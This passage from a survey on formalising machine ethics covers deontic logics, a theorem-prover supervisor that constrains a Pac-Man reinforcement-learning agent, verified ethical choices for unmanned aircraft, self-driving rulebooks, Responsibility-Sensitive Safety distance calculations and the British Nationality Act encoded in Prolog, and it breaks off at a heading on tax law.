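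Benzmüller and colleagues tested system E with LogiKEy, their framework for experimenting with ethical and legal codes. LogiKEy translates a deontic logic into higher-order logic, for which good general-purpose provers already exist. Translating system E takes about 30 lines of code. Their test combines European data protection law with a customer's contract. A company must process personal data lawfully. If it does, the contract obliges it to keep the data. If it processes the data unlawfully, the law obliges it to erase them. The company has processed data about a man called Peter unlawfully.

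In standard deontic logic, the provers derived a duty to erase the data, a duty to keep them, and a duty to kill Mary, who is named in the example but plays no other part in it. In system E, a program that searches for models found one in which all the premises are true, so they are consistent. It also found a counterexample to the duty to kill Mary.

But the premises in system E also imply an unconditional duty to keep Peter's data, because in the best worlds the company processed them lawfully. A compliance program can derive the duty to erase them only if it conditions on the unlawful processing. Without that condition, it would keep data the law requires it to delete.

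Dyadic logic also deals better with broken duties than with conflicting ones. If O(e/p) and O(¬e/p) both hold, then the robot both enters and stays out in every best world where p is true. This is impossible, so there are no such worlds, every statement is trivially true in all of them, and everything is obligatory given p. The designer can prevent this by writing the exception into the condition, so that the robot must stay out given that the room is occupied, but must enter given that it is occupied and someone has collapsed. These two obligations are consistent in System E.

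Because this flexibility lets extra facts change a duty, "stay out, given that the room is occupied" does not imply "stay out, given that the room is occupied and it is Tuesday". The designer has to add the assumption that Tuesdays make no difference, much as early users of the situation calculus had to state that moving an object doesn't change its colour.

### Reasons with priorities

The philosopher John Horty, who also devised the logic behind the hospital robots, later developed a theory that starts from explicit norms instead of a ranking of worlds. Benzmüller and colleagues note that it builds on Reiter's default logic. Each norm is a default rule that gives a reason for its conclusion when its condition is true. The designer can rank the rules, and a reason is overridden if a higher-ranked rule gives a reason for the opposite conclusion.

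The designer of the office robot could rank "if someone has collapsed, go in" above "if the room is occupied, stay out", and the robot then ought to go in. Without a ranking, the rules support two equally good sets of conclusions, as in the example of Nixon, who is both a Quaker and a Republican. Horty considers two ways to interpret such a tie. Either the robot has both duties and faces a dilemma, or it has only the duties common to both sets and so has no duty either to go in or to stay out.

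Because Jones stays at home, the conclusion that he goes is excluded. The rule about what to do if he goes never applies, and under the rule about staying at home, he should not announce himself. This is good advice. But the simplest version of the theory no longer derives the duty to go, so its output contains no sign that Jones did anything wrong. A robot that has to report its failures would need to calculate separately what it ought to have done.

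*Defeasible deontic logic* keeps a record of the broken duty. As Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) explain in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, it has strict rules without exceptions, defeasible rules that hold unless something overrides them, and *defeaters*, which can only block a conclusion and are useful for stating permissions. A superiority relation determines which of two conflicting rules wins. To prove a duty to do p from defeasible rules, a prover needs an applicable rule for p. It must also show that each rule against p either doesn't apply or is beaten by a stronger rule for p.

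In this logic, only another norm can defeat the duty to go, so the duty still holds when Jones stays at home. The prover therefore derives both Og and ¬g, which together represent a violation, and it also derives O¬t. The rule "If Jones goes, he ought to tell them" doesn't apply when he stays at home, but "If Jones *ought* to go, he ought to tell them" does, and the designer then has to rank the rule against telling above it.

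When two conflicting rules are equally strong, the prover can derive neither duty. The logic treats anything it doesn't forbid as weakly permitted, so the office robot may either enter or stay out. The conflict doesn't make every statement provable, but a gatekeeper relying on weak permission would let the robot leave Ben on the floor if nobody had ranked his life above his privacy.

These logics can therefore represent a conflict without deriving absurd duties from it, but people must supply a ranking or an exception to resolve it. Some programs get this information from judgements about cases. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes MedEthEx, an adviser for medical dilemmas. It gives each duty a weight, adds up how well each action satisfies the duties, and recommends the action with the highest total. It learns from examples which action should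 take precedence, so ethicists don't have to state a general ranking. But they still have to judge the examples, and a new dilemma may depend on a factor that none of the examples contained.

### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues used defeasible deontic logic to control a program that had learned to play Pac-Man. The program learned by *reinforcement learning*, trying out actions and coming to prefer those that led to more points. Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two ghosts. He gets 10 points per pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, but loses one point per time step and 500 if a ghost catches him. After he eats one of two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared", and he can eat them for 200 points each.

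The researchers made Pac-Man "vegan" by forbidding him to eat ghosts. In a "vegetarian" version, he may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one. Before each move, the supervisor works as follows:

1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and a list of possible actions from north, south, east, west and stop.
2. It translates the positions into facts and adds rules about what counts as what. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and within one cell of where Pac-Man would arrive.
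3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which actions the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the learned policy chooses the best of the rest.

The rule in step 2 is deliberately cautious. Pac-Man doesn't know where the ghost will move next, so any action that could reasonably lead to eating it counts as eating it.

The maximum score is 2,170 points, or 1,370 without eating ghosts, so a perfect player who obeys the vegan norm loses 800 points, more than a third of the total. Since the policy was trained to collect those points, it would often break the norm if the supervisor didn't remove the option of eating ghosts.

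Sometimes every possible action breaks a norm, for instance when scared ghosts are close on all sides. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each action, it adds the assumption that Pac-Man ought to do it, runs the prover, and computes

score = number of norms applied − number of norms defeated

An action that complies with two norms and violates one gets a score of 1, and the supervisor chooses the action with the highest score. This method always gives an answer, but it counts every norm equally. In a hospital, a rule against waking patients would weigh as much as a rule against injuring them, and a designer who split one rule into two would double its influence. Drechsler and Plump's ranking of properties avoids this problem, though its designers have to choose the priorities.

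The supervisor also logs each violation. In the vegetarian game, the researchers achieved full compliance only after using this log to write additional norms. Checking one move at a time doesn't stop Pac-Man from walking into a position where he has no compliant move left. Neufeld and colleagues later used the logs to confirm that violations had been unavoidable when they happened. They also tested permissions, a contrary-to-duty obligation about how Pac-Man should behave after breaking a norm, and norms that make it harder for him to win.

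The researchers can change the norms without retraining the agent because the norms are separate from the learned policy. An alternative is a *shield*, a safety filter that a program computes in advance from a formula about how events may unfold over time. Neufeld and colleagues argue that the temporal logic commonly used for shields cannot properly express a duty that depends on a violation.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the supervisor in *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules. The researchers trained the agent on 250 games and evaluated the supervisor on 1,000. One of their norms forbids Pac-Man to stop where a scared ghost could run into him and be eaten, but they note that he may still eat one.

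*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the supervisor during training as well, so that the agent can learn to avoid violations. The learning method couldn't handle the full maze, so the researchers reduced it to a 5 by 3 grid with one ghost. Their norm requires Pac-Man to be "benevolent" at all times. Further rules define benevolence, including one that says eating a person isn't benevolent. The prover can apply this definition, but people had to decide what benevolence excludes and whom it protects.

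Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, instead train agents to minimise penalties for violations. They report that this works for contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and deadlines. But a penalty only discourages a violation, whereas the supervisor blocks it whenever a compliant action exists. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) is a recent work on norm-following agents.

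The knowledge problems of earlier sections are easy in Pac-Man, which has five actions and three characters and always gives the supervisor every character's position. The game therefore tests whether the logic can handle conflicts and violations when the facts are known.

### What one ought to do without knowing the facts

Horty devised three puzzles about duties that depend on unknown facts. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) discuss them in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*. Someone puts a coin on a table, heads or tails up, and hides it. An agent can bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet. A correct bet always wins €10 and a wrong bet wins nothing, but the payment for not betting varies:

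| Payment for not betting | What the agent knows it ought to do, in Horty's original logic | What it subjectively ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | Gamble | Nothing in particular; all three choices are acceptable |
| €10 | Nothing about gambling | Not gamble |
| €0 | Win | Gamble, on either side |

Horty's original logic bases duties on the best available action in the actual situation. An agent that bets on a hidden coin wins €10 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. If not betting pays €5, the best action is to bet correctly, whichever way up the coin is, so the agent knows that it ought to gamble, although it could easily end up with nothing. If not betting pays €10, the agent plainly should avoid the risk, but the logic doesn't derive this, because a correct bet would be equally good. If not betting pays nothing, the agent knows that it ought to win but not which side to bet on.

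Ramírez Abarca and Broersen call these duties *objective* and add *subjective* ones. An action is subjectively acceptable unless some other action is at least as good in every situation the agent can't rule out, and better in at least one. A subjective duty is whatever all the acceptable actions have in common. These definitions produce the last column of the table. They also give a sound and complete set of axioms for their logic, which a theorem prover would need. Horty solved the puzzles by classifying actions into types, but Ramírez Abarca and Broersen argue that his solution is harder to axiomatise.

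The first row shows a limit of using subjective duties for safety. Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, and a robot can't tell which. It has a drug for each disease, but giving the wrong one will kill the patient. A third drug relieves the symptoms of both diseases. These choices have the same structure as the bet with €5 for not betting, so all three drugs are acceptable under this logic. Most doctors would give the third. The logic can't recommend it because it compares outcomes one situation at a time, without accounting for how likely each situation is or how much is at stake.

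### When the reports conflict

The agent with the coin has no information about which side is up. Other agents have too much, from sources that disagree. Bringsjord and colleagues designed an *adjudicator* for this problem and illustrated it with a military squad that wants to destroy a former hospital. Terrorists may be using the building, but there may be civilians inside. The adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect. The researchers take all the conditions except one as settled, which leaves the question of whether destroying the building would have a sufficient net benefit. Four reports arrive:

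| Source | Report | Does it support a net benefit? | Strength of the adjudicator's belief that there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone | Nobody is inside | No | Level 3 |
| Low-altitude drone with a software fault | Someone is both inside and not inside | Undecided | Level 2 |
| Wall-penetrating radar | Two people are inside, apparently assembling a weapon | Yes | Level 1 |
| Low-altitude drone after a repair | The people are civilians, and the "weapon" is a car engine | No | Level 3 |

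The levels differ from those in the laboratory's earlier work on strength factors. Level 1 means that at least one other agent believes a statement. Level 2 means that believing it is more reasonable than withholding judgement, and level 3 means that believing it is also more reasonable than believing the opposite. Level 4 means that every agent believes it. What counts as reasonable depends on how many agents hold each view. The adjudicator ends at level 3, so it doesn't approve the attack.

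The faulty drone's contradiction doesn't make every statement provable, because the adjudicator reasons about what the drone *believes* without adopting the belief. This is a useful safeguard for any system that takes reports from unreliable sensors. The levels are less convincing, because the published definitions don't seem to explain the fall from level 2 to level 1. The radar's report changes neither the number of agents that see no net benefit nor the number that are undecided.

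Bringsjord and colleagues also consider an objection based on Arrow's impossibility theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that no method of combining individual preferences into a group preference can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one individual dictates the result. They reply that their agents supply statements backed by arguments rather than preferences. They accept that the adjudicator is close to a dictator, although they prefer the term "philosopher king". They acknowledge that they have implemented only part of the reasoning, that they assumed the sensors' perceptual abilities, and that people may have to write the system's knowledge by hand.

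In the example, however, the adjudicator counts conclusions without checking whether the reasons for them are consistent. Both drones report that the attack has no benefit, the high-altitude drone because it classifies the building as empty and the repaired drone because it classifies the people inside as civilians. The adjudicator counts these reports as agreement against the radar even though their reasons contradict each other. Since both the radar and the repaired drone detected people, the adjudicator has good grounds to discard the report of an empty building. That would leave one report on each side, and someone would have to tell the adjudicator which sensor is better at distinguishing a weapon from a car engine.

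## Ranked rules for aircraft and cars

Ranking duties can settle conflicts that more information would not, which matters most for machines that can't stop and consult an overseer. An unmanned aircraft low on fuel has to land somewhere, even if landing at any available site would break a rule.

### An unmanned aircraft with failed brakes

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a prototype of a program that makes such choices. The program normally uses plans that programmers wrote in advance and that comply with the Rules of the Air, the regulations pilots follow. It starts ethical reasoning only when no such plan applies or the one it tried isn't working. It then requests new plans from a separate route planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the program chooses the plan whose violations are least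 serious.

In one scenario, the aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner offers three plans. The numbers show how bad each violation is, with 4 the worst:

| Plan | Concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to the aircraft itself (1), hitting the runway lights (2) |
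| Turn right | Damage to the aircraft itself (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | Hitting the manned aircraft (4) |

The program compares the worst violation in each plan and chooses to turn left. If two plans tie on their worst violation, it compares their other violations. In another scenario, the aircraft is short of fuel and can land on an empty road, in a field with power lines, or in a field with people. The field with people is the worst choice. Both other options put critical infrastructure at risk, but landing near the power lines also risks hitting objects on the ground, so the aircraft lands on the road.

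The program ignores how badly a plan violates a concern, so it ranks a field with one person in it the same as a field with a hundred.

Each phase of flight has its own list of ranks, because moving ten metres to the left can endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but not when it is in the air. These lists should refine a general order in which harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. But the list for the brake failure ranks hitting the runway lights as worse than damaging the aircraft, which reverses the general order of aircraft and property. The prototype contains only the specific lists, so it can't detect the discrepancy.

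### What the model checker proved

A *model checker* is a program that goes through every possible run of a model and tests whether a property holds in all of them. Dennis and colleagues used one on a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then suggests turning left, making an emergency landing or returning to base. The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so that each plan could succeed or fail. It explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds for each property. One of the four properties was

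□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

where □ means "always", B means "the agent believes", and φ₄ is the rule against colliding with aircraft. So if the agent believes that its chosen plan risks such a collision, it also believes that every untried plan does. The other three properties cover the less serious concerns. Together they show that whenever the chosen plan violates a concern, each untried plan violates one that is at least as serious.

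This is slightly weaker than proving that the agent always picks the best plan. In the fuel scenario, an agent that landed near the power lines would satisfy properties of the same form, because landing on the road also endangers infrastructure and landing in the other field endangers people. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of this kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option.

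The proof in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) also shows only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". In the runway scenario, the program concludes that all is well unless it believes the brakes have failed. This is the closed-world assumption again, so the program treats brakes as working if their failure goes undetected. The agent also trusts the planner's labels, which the researchers wrote by hand for each scenario. If the planner overlooked the person on the right, turning right would seem to risk only damage to the aircraft, so the agent would turn right and the proof would still be valid.

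The proof also does not support the ranking itself. The paper accidentally illustrates this, because its printed program for the brake failure lists the ranks in reverse, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting the manned aircraft. Under the paper's own definition, the best plan would be to continue straight into the manned aircraft. This is presumably a slip, because the paper reports that the agent turned left. A model checker could catch it if someone had written the properties from the correct order, but with properties written from the reversed list, it would have verified that whenever the aircraft's brakes fail, it drives into the manned one.

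Dennis and colleagues assume that the designer knows every context and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two contexts overlap, their lists may contain concerns that nobody has ranked against each other. For unknown contexts, they suggest that the aircraft could query a local software agent about what counts as harm there. The aircraft would then have to rely on an agent that its designer had never examined.

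### Verifying ethics when people disagree

People disagree about whether to divert a runaway trolley, so no verifier can check that a system gives the correct answer. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) identify two kinds of property that engineers can still check.

One kind of proof shows that a program correctly applies the ethical theory its designers chose. The aircraft proof does this, as does a later one about a robot that tries to keep a person away from danger. The robot ranks its possible tasks by Asimov's three laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. A model checker tried all the ways two or three tasks could compare under each law. It confirmed that the robot chose a task that violated the third law only when every other task violated the first or second. Dennis and Fisher stress that this did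 not validate the laws themselves.

The other kind of property concerns particular scenarios where people do agree. Dennis and Fisher list four possible sites for the aircraft that has to land, including an empty field where landing harms nothing. They checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available. This tests the ranking as well as the program, because a ranking that preferred the road would fail this check.

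Dennis and Fisher argue against relying on the alternative of having the people affected review and approve the values and priorities. Their example is a smart home they had programmed with the doctrine of double effect. The house can switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. Keeping people safe is worth 10, and having the lights on is worth −1 because it uses electricity. When there is a fire at night, the house has to switch on the lights so that people can see to leave. But the doctrine forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one, and using electricity is a bad effect, so the house does not evacuate anyone.

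Each line of this specification looks reasonable, and most people would probably have approved it. The problem shows up only when someone checks whether the house always evacuates in a fire. The developers could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, rather than as a means to the evacuation. This is sensible, but they chose it because they already knew that the house should evacuate, and in a real dilemma nobody could say which fix gives the right result.

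Research on both kinds of property continues. Drechsler and Plump describe work by Ghosh and Smith, who classify a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Ghosh and Smith use a model checker to analyse how the drone behaves as its environment changes, including in settings with several agents.

### Traffic law in temporal logic

Cars have an advantage over the smart home, because their designers can start from a legal code that already exists. But traffic law is mostly about sequences of events, which ordinary logic expresses clumsily. *Linear temporal logic* adds operators such as G, "at every moment from now on", and F, "at some moment from now on". *Metric temporal logic* also allows time limits. For example, a rule that a driver must restore a safe gap within three seconds after another car cuts in could be written

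G(cut_in → F₍₀,₃₎ safe_gap)

The logic makes the timing exact, but someone still has to define "cut_in" and "safe_gap" in terms of positions and speeds. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". They study the law and translate it into linear temporal logic.

Progress in formalising traffic rules has been piecemeal. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) lists earlier projects, including one on three German overtaking rules and another on overtaking to the left and right under the Queensland code. The Queensland project used priorities to settle conflicts between rules. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) translates rules from the British Highway Code into *timed automata*, diagrams of states with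 clocks attached, and suggests running several in parallel to find rules that might conflict. *TR2MTL* (2024) uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. This should speed up the work, but someone still has to check each translation.

Researchers can test such formulas on recorded traffic. Esterle and colleagues evaluated their rules for dual carriageways on a public dataset. Another common source is highD, a set of drone recordings of ordinary drivers on German motorways. If many recorded drivers violate a formula, they may be breaking the law, or the formula may be stricter than the law. The recording alone can't show which. It also can't show how these drivers would have reacted to an automated car, because their recorded movements are fixed.

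Temporal logic describes what happens and has no separate notion of what ought to happen. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) therefore use a dedicated framework to reason about a car's obligations separately from its mission. Other work, such as *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), combines traffic rules with machine learning.

### Rulebooks and the solid line

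A temporal formula is either true or false of a journey, so if every possible journey makes some formula false, the formulas are little help in choosing between them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues addressed this problem at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Their rules are functions that measure how badly an outcome violates them, with zero meaning full compliance. The rule for a speed limit of 45 km/h might measure how long the car exceeds it. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone at least slows down as much as it can.

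A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with priorities between them. Let r(x) be how much outcome x violates rule r. Then x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y). So x can violate a rule more than y does and still be at least as good only if it violates a more important rule less.

Suppose a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. It can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, or cross a double solid line into an empty lane. If the rules against collisions and crossing the line were both absolute, neither option would be allowed. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions higher, so the car crosses the line. A similar rulebook lets a car that has stopped behind a parked vehicle cross the lane boundary, because it ranks being blocked as worse than leaving the lane.

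A rulebook can leave some priorities undecided. In one example, an engineer can decide later whether keeping within the lane is more important than keeping well clear of an obstacle. Censi and colleagues tried both orders on a research car, a Renault Zoe. The car squeezed past a stationary vehicle without leaving its lane when lane keeping ranked first, and crossed the lane boundary when clearance did. They also prove that adding a priority between unranked rules, or adding a new rule below all the others, never reverses a strict preference the rulebook already had. A company could therefore start with an international rulebook and add local rules for each country. The guarantee does not apply to a new rule placed above the others.

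Their most revealing experiment tested how blame affected the planner's choice of path. The researchers made two simulated vehicles suddenly appear in the planner's input about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s with its braking limited to 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and couldn't avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more time to slow down. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic. The second rulebook therefore led to a harder impact but avoided blame, a result that a court might approve of but the passengers might not.

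Strict priorities also let the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweigh any loss on the lower ones. If the top rule measured expected harm to people, the best plan would usually be to stay parked. The designer therefore has to write the top rules so that a car can comply with them fully and still drive.

Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in their production code, for a limited area of operation. They estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They also argued that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability, after an informed public debate.

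### The safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a formal model that defines when a car is driving carefully enough for a collision not to be its fault. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, and published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as an alternative to proving safety by test mileage. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They calculate that to show a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it for about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to its planning software.

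They also reject the goal of never being in an accident. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop the others from driving into it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the parking lot. RSS instead interprets the *duty of care*, the legal requirement to take reasonable care when one's acts could harm others. It formalises five rules:

1. Never run into the car ahead.
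2. When moving into another lane, leave the drivers there enough room.
3. Don't insist on the right of way if another driver fails to yield it.
4. Drive more cautiously where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would lead to a different one.

The fifth rule answers part of the objection about blame by forbidding a car to let a collision happen merely because someone else is at fault. The rule doesn't apply to the Renault experiment, where every way of avoiding one collision led to another.

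For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine the worst case they consider reasonable. The car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. During its response time, the car behind is still accelerating, and only then does it start to brake. The safe distance is the gap at which it just avoids a collision:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking the rear car will achieve, and B is the maximum braking expected of the front car.

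Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The response time is 1 second, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². By the time the rear car starts braking, it has reached 22 m/s.

| Part of the calculation | b = 4 m/s² | b = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, response time: 20 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² | 21 m | 21 m |
| Rear car, braking: 22²/(2b) | 60.5 m | 40.3 m |
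| Minus front car, braking: 20²/(2 × 8) | 25 m | 25 m |
| Safe distance | 56.5 m | 36.3 m |

If the gap becomes too short, the rear car has its response time to react, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. If every driver kept to the assumptions and responded properly, there would be no accidents.

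The duties in RSS are also chosen so that they don't conflict. A car in traffic can calculate how much it may accelerate with respect to each neighbour separately, and then obey the strictest limit. This works because the front car has no duty to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind. If it did, it could be obliged to accelerate and brake at the same time. RSS therefore avoids the conflicts that deontic logics struggle to represent.

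### How hard will the car brake?

The cars, the speeds and the proof are the same in both cases, so the 20-metre difference between the two safe distances comes entirely from b. Choosing b involves a judgement about acceptable risk.

Suppose a regulator sets b at 6 m/s², and a car follows at the required 36.3 metres, but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². In the worst case, the front car brakes at its limit just as the car behind is speeding up, and the car behind hits the stopped front car at about 46 km/h. This combination is rare, but the formula contains no probabilities, so it doesn't account for how rare. The regulator has to decide how many wet roads, worn tyres and heavy loads may fall outside the assumption.

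Setting b at 4 m/s² has drawbacks too. With cars 5 metres long, a lane at this speed can carry about 1,740 cars an hour at the shorter distance, but only about 1,170 at the longer one. Many drivers learn to keep a two-second gap, which is 40 metres at this speed, so a car that keeps 56.5 metres would seem timid to them.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff, mainly in terms of B. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. In the example with b at 4 m/s², the safe distance would grow to 81.5 metres. They argue that regulators should set reasonable values for all the parameters, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads. This is a fair reply to the charge that the company picks its own standard of care, but regulators would still have to decide what "reasonable",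 the vague word in the duty of care, means when they set the parameters.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the reasoning by machine. They modelled two cars in a single lane as a *hybrid system*, which combines a controller's discrete decisions with continuous motion, and used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the cars never collide. The proof rests on a condition that stays true throughout the drive. With x₁ and x₂ for the positions of the rear and front cars, it is roughly

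x₁ + v₁²/(2b) ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2B)

The rear car's stopping point is never beyond the front car's. The proof covers every controller that stays within the RSS limits, so engineers who change how a car drives don't have to prove its safety again if they show that the new controller stays within those limits.

Strauss and Mitsch also address the case where the model is wrong. From the model they derive *monitors*, small formulas that compare successive measurements and detect motion the model doesn't allow. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the model's limit is 8, a monitor can report that the proof no longer applies. The parcel robot had no way to detect that its register was incomplete. But the monitor's warning comes only once the front car is already braking too hard, when the gap may already be too short. Monitors also depend on sensor measurements, so they won't help with a vehicle the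 sensors have missed.

Supporters have promoted RSS as a common standard. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page lists a software library intended to help with standardisation and a paper applying the model to pre-crash scenarios from the American road safety agency. Slides hosted by NIST, the American standards institute, describe RSS as a technology-neutral benchmark for regulators. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions such models make about other road users. Agreeing on which assumptions to state would make different companies' cars easier to compare, but it would not settle the numbers. The slides say that the unwritten rules of the road, such as keeping a safe distance and not cutting off other drivers, are flexible and depend on culture. A car that crosses a border might therefore need a new value of b, although the proof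 would stay the same.

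## Laws and fairness written as formulas

With RSS, regulators still have to decide what counts as reasonable braking. Statutes look like an easier starting point for a specification, because a legislature has already debated the values in them and professional drafters have tried to state those values exactly.

### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

The controversial British Nationality Act 1981 took effect on 1 January 1983 and introduced several new classes of citizenship. That summer, Fariba Sadri, a student in the logic programming group at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of its 73 pages into logic without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) estimates that the complete Act comes to about 500 rules. *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming* (Tiscornia, 1995) counts the project among the first and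 best known of its kind.

The group used Prolog, a programming language in which each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. Section 1(1) of the Act covers people born in the United Kingdom. Slightly simplified, its rule is that x acquires British citizenship on date y if

- x was born in the UK on date y,
- y is 1 January 1983 or later, and
- x has a parent who on date y is a British citizen or is settled in the UK.

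Prolog works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions. Suppose an official wants to know whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts the official for any fact it can't derive, and the official enters that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 and that William is his father. The program then checks whether William was a British citizen when Peter was born. Under section 11(1), William became one on 1 January 1983 if he had until then been a citizen of the UK and Colonies with the right to live in the UK. The official confirms both facts, so William meets the condition for a parent and Peter was born a citizen. On request, the program prints every rule and fact it used.

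Peter must also not have lost his citizenship since. The program checks this with *negation as failure*, which treats "not P" as established when every way of showing P fails. This applies the closed-world assumption to a single condition, and it suits a statute that gives a general rule followed by a list of exceptions. If nobody can show that an exception covers Peter, the general rule stands. Sergot and colleagues warn against relying on negation as failure everywhere, because another law might also confer citizenship, and it is "notoriously difficult" to find every provision that bears on a case.

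Abandoned babies broke the method. Under section 1(2), a newborn whom someone finds abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The obvious encoding is that the baby is a citizen if the program fails to show that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent. This contains two negations, and if both are negation as failure, the program reasons as follows:

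1. Nobody knows who the parents are, so the program fails to show that the baby has a qualifying parent.
2. It concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. The contrary now counts as shown, so the baby does not acquire citizenship under this section.

The drafters wanted the opposite. Sergot and colleagues fixed the rule by accepting the contrary only when the user has identified both the father and the mother and neither qualifies. A baby with unknown parents is then a citizen. If the parents are found later and neither qualified, the program has to withdraw its conclusion. Encoding the rule revealed that the Act has no provision for that case.

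### Open texture

The Act also contains undefined phrases, such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program treats each one as met and adds it to the answer as a condition, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character". The Secretary of State may extend a time limit from twelve months to six years in special circumstances, so the program has one rule for the normal limit and another that applies only if the Secretary of State has decided to extend it.

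The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why such phrases are hard to eliminate. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but whether it covers a child's electric toy car is doubtful, and a dictionary won't settle it. Hart called this uncertainty *open texture* and gave two reasons for it. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and because they never thought about toy cars, they haven't decided how much quiet they would give up for the children's pleasure. When the case arises, someone has to make that choice. Hart held that judges and officials who do so exercise discretion, because the rule doesn't already contain an answer.

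A programmer could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. That definition settles the case of the toy car, but it also unintentionally bans motorised wheelchairs. The programmer has exercised the discretion for all future cases before seeing any of them.

In the nationality program, the Secretary of State keeps the discretion the Act grants, and whoever answers the program's questions judges Peter's character. But Sergot and colleagues, who encoded the Act, made some decisions themselves. The Act doesn't give the date on which an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. They thought the wording pointed to the day of birth, but chose the day someone finds the baby because nobody is likely to know the birth date. They also had to work out what the drafters meant by a person who "would have" become a citizen but for having died, and replaced the phrase with extra rules for people who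 died before the Act took effect.

Even the choice of logic can be a legal decision. Benzmüller and colleagues let LogiKEy users revise the underlying logic as well as the norms when a test case gives a strange result. In their data-protection example, the same premises implied a duty to kill Mary in one logic but not in another. Few lawyers would think to check which deontic logic a compliance program uses.

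### Tax law in Catala

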